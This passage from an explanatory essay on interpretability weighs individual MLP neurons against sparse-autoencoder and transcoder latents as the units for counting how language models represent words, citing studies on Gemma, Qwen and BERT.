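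A latent for one token can also be spread across many neurons. Bricken and colleagues found many latents in their smaller autoencoders that respond to just one token, apparently every time it occurs. One responds to a capital P at the start of a word, as when the tokenizer splits "Pattern" into "P" and "attern". Bricken and colleagues do not report how many neurons each of these latents involves, but if these are like most latents in Nanda's replication, the number is more than ten.

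### How many latents does a word have?

Latents don't provide a fixed count either. In larger autoencoders, the latent for "P" splits into several that respond to the letter in different contexts. One of the larger autoencoders has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. The model may make these distinctions itself, because different nouns follow "the" in physics texts than in mathematical ones. Bricken and colleagues think it does, but they say the training penalty may also favour overly specific latents. Either way, the number of latents for "the" depends on how large an autoencoder the researchers train.

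Latents for single tokens are also the least convincing evidence that a model has learned something. When Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result, they still found latents for tokens such as "file" and "nature". Most of the other latents in the shuffled model made no sense, whereas those in the trained model were often interpretable. Heap and colleagues later found similar single-token latents in larger models with random weights.

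Even with ideal directions, some words need more than one unit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which units like those in a sparse autoencoder can pick out a set of inputs exactly. A single unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a set only if a flat boundary separates that set from everything else. If three words lie on a line at 1, 2 and 3, a single unit can pick out either of the outer words. The middle word needs two units, such as one active above 1.5 and another active below 2.5, and it is present when both are active.

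### Neurons in disguise

Many researchers also use transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder is meant to replace an MLP with something easier to interpret. It reads the vector that enters the MLP and predicts the vector that comes out, using a few active latents from a large set. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of these latents are copies of single MLP neurons.

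In a study of 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, a latent counted as a "neuron feature" if the direction it reads and the direction it writes both closely matched those of the same neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these latents were 6% to 37% of the total, depending on the model, but they were active much more often than the others and accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity.

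MLP activations in these models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two signs usually respond to different inputs, so they counted each neuron twice. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 by this count. Researchers who all use MLP activations as the unit can therefore get counts that differ by a factor of two.

The other latents seem to depend more on chance. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 32,000 latents, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. When each had a million, only about 22,000 appeared in both.

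Neuron features also match the original MLP's behavior more closely than the other transcoder features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how transcoders and MLPs respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both a whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but 0.05 for the remaining features. Keeping only the most active MLP neurons, with a small learned correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although transcoders reproduced each layer's output more accurately.

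The case for counting neurons is strong. Neurons are part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model will have the same list, whereas a learned set of directions can change with the random initialization and the size of the set. If most of the stable and useful directions turn out to be neurons anyway, learning them adds a source of error for little benefit.

### What neurons miss

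The strongest evidence for directions comes from rare and specific words and phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they chose the single neuron and the single transcoder latent that detected it best, then checked which text activated each one most. This text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for latents and in none of the cases for neurons.

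The neurons still contained the information. Probes that read eight of them ranked a passage with the phrase above one without it about 98% to 99% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that a few polysemantic neurons can together identify a phrase even if none is specific to it. Getting one unit per phrase therefore requires a direction that combines several neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same for the concept "red". When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for it, three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 became active. Some transcoder latents that mixed two to four neurons responded specifically to "red". So the same activity can be counted as three neurons or one latent.

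There is also reason to expect models to share neurons between words, because sharing can lower prediction error. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is active in only one context, the model predicts the next word perfectly there but has to guess among three words in the other contexts. Its average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is active in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two words, and the error is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training would therefore favour sharing the neuron, even though a neuron specific to one word would be easier to interpret.

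The case against learned directions has weaknesses too. Some latents recur across training runs without matching a neuron. In another type of transcoder, where each latent has its own learned threshold, about 67,000 of 262,000 latents appeared in both runs, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these latents. They also looked mainly at the strongest activations, where neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents, but latents were clearly easier to interpret across a neuron's whole range of activity.

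Finding a direction for a phrase does not prove that the model uses it. Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran the phrase test with two types of transcoder on Qwen 3 4B. The share of latents whose top text contained the phrase was 21.7% for one type and only 2.6% for the other, but probes that read the latents did about equally well with both. How specific a latent is to a phrase can therefore depend more on how researchers train the transcoder than on the language model.

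Both sides may be right about different parts of a model. Neuron features are common from the middle layers onward but rare in the early layers, where models combine tokens into words and phrases. So the evidence for neurons is strongest in the layers that prepare the output, and directions seem more useful for input words.

Repeating the BERT experiment with the 36,864 MLP activations would help show which view fits that model. If BERT encodes words mainly in a few hidden units, groups much smaller than 250 should be enough to recover a word. If it encodes words in directions across many hidden units, the groups would have to stay large, but maximising a single well-chosen latent might recover the word. However, a failure with small groups would be as hard to interpret as in the original experiment.
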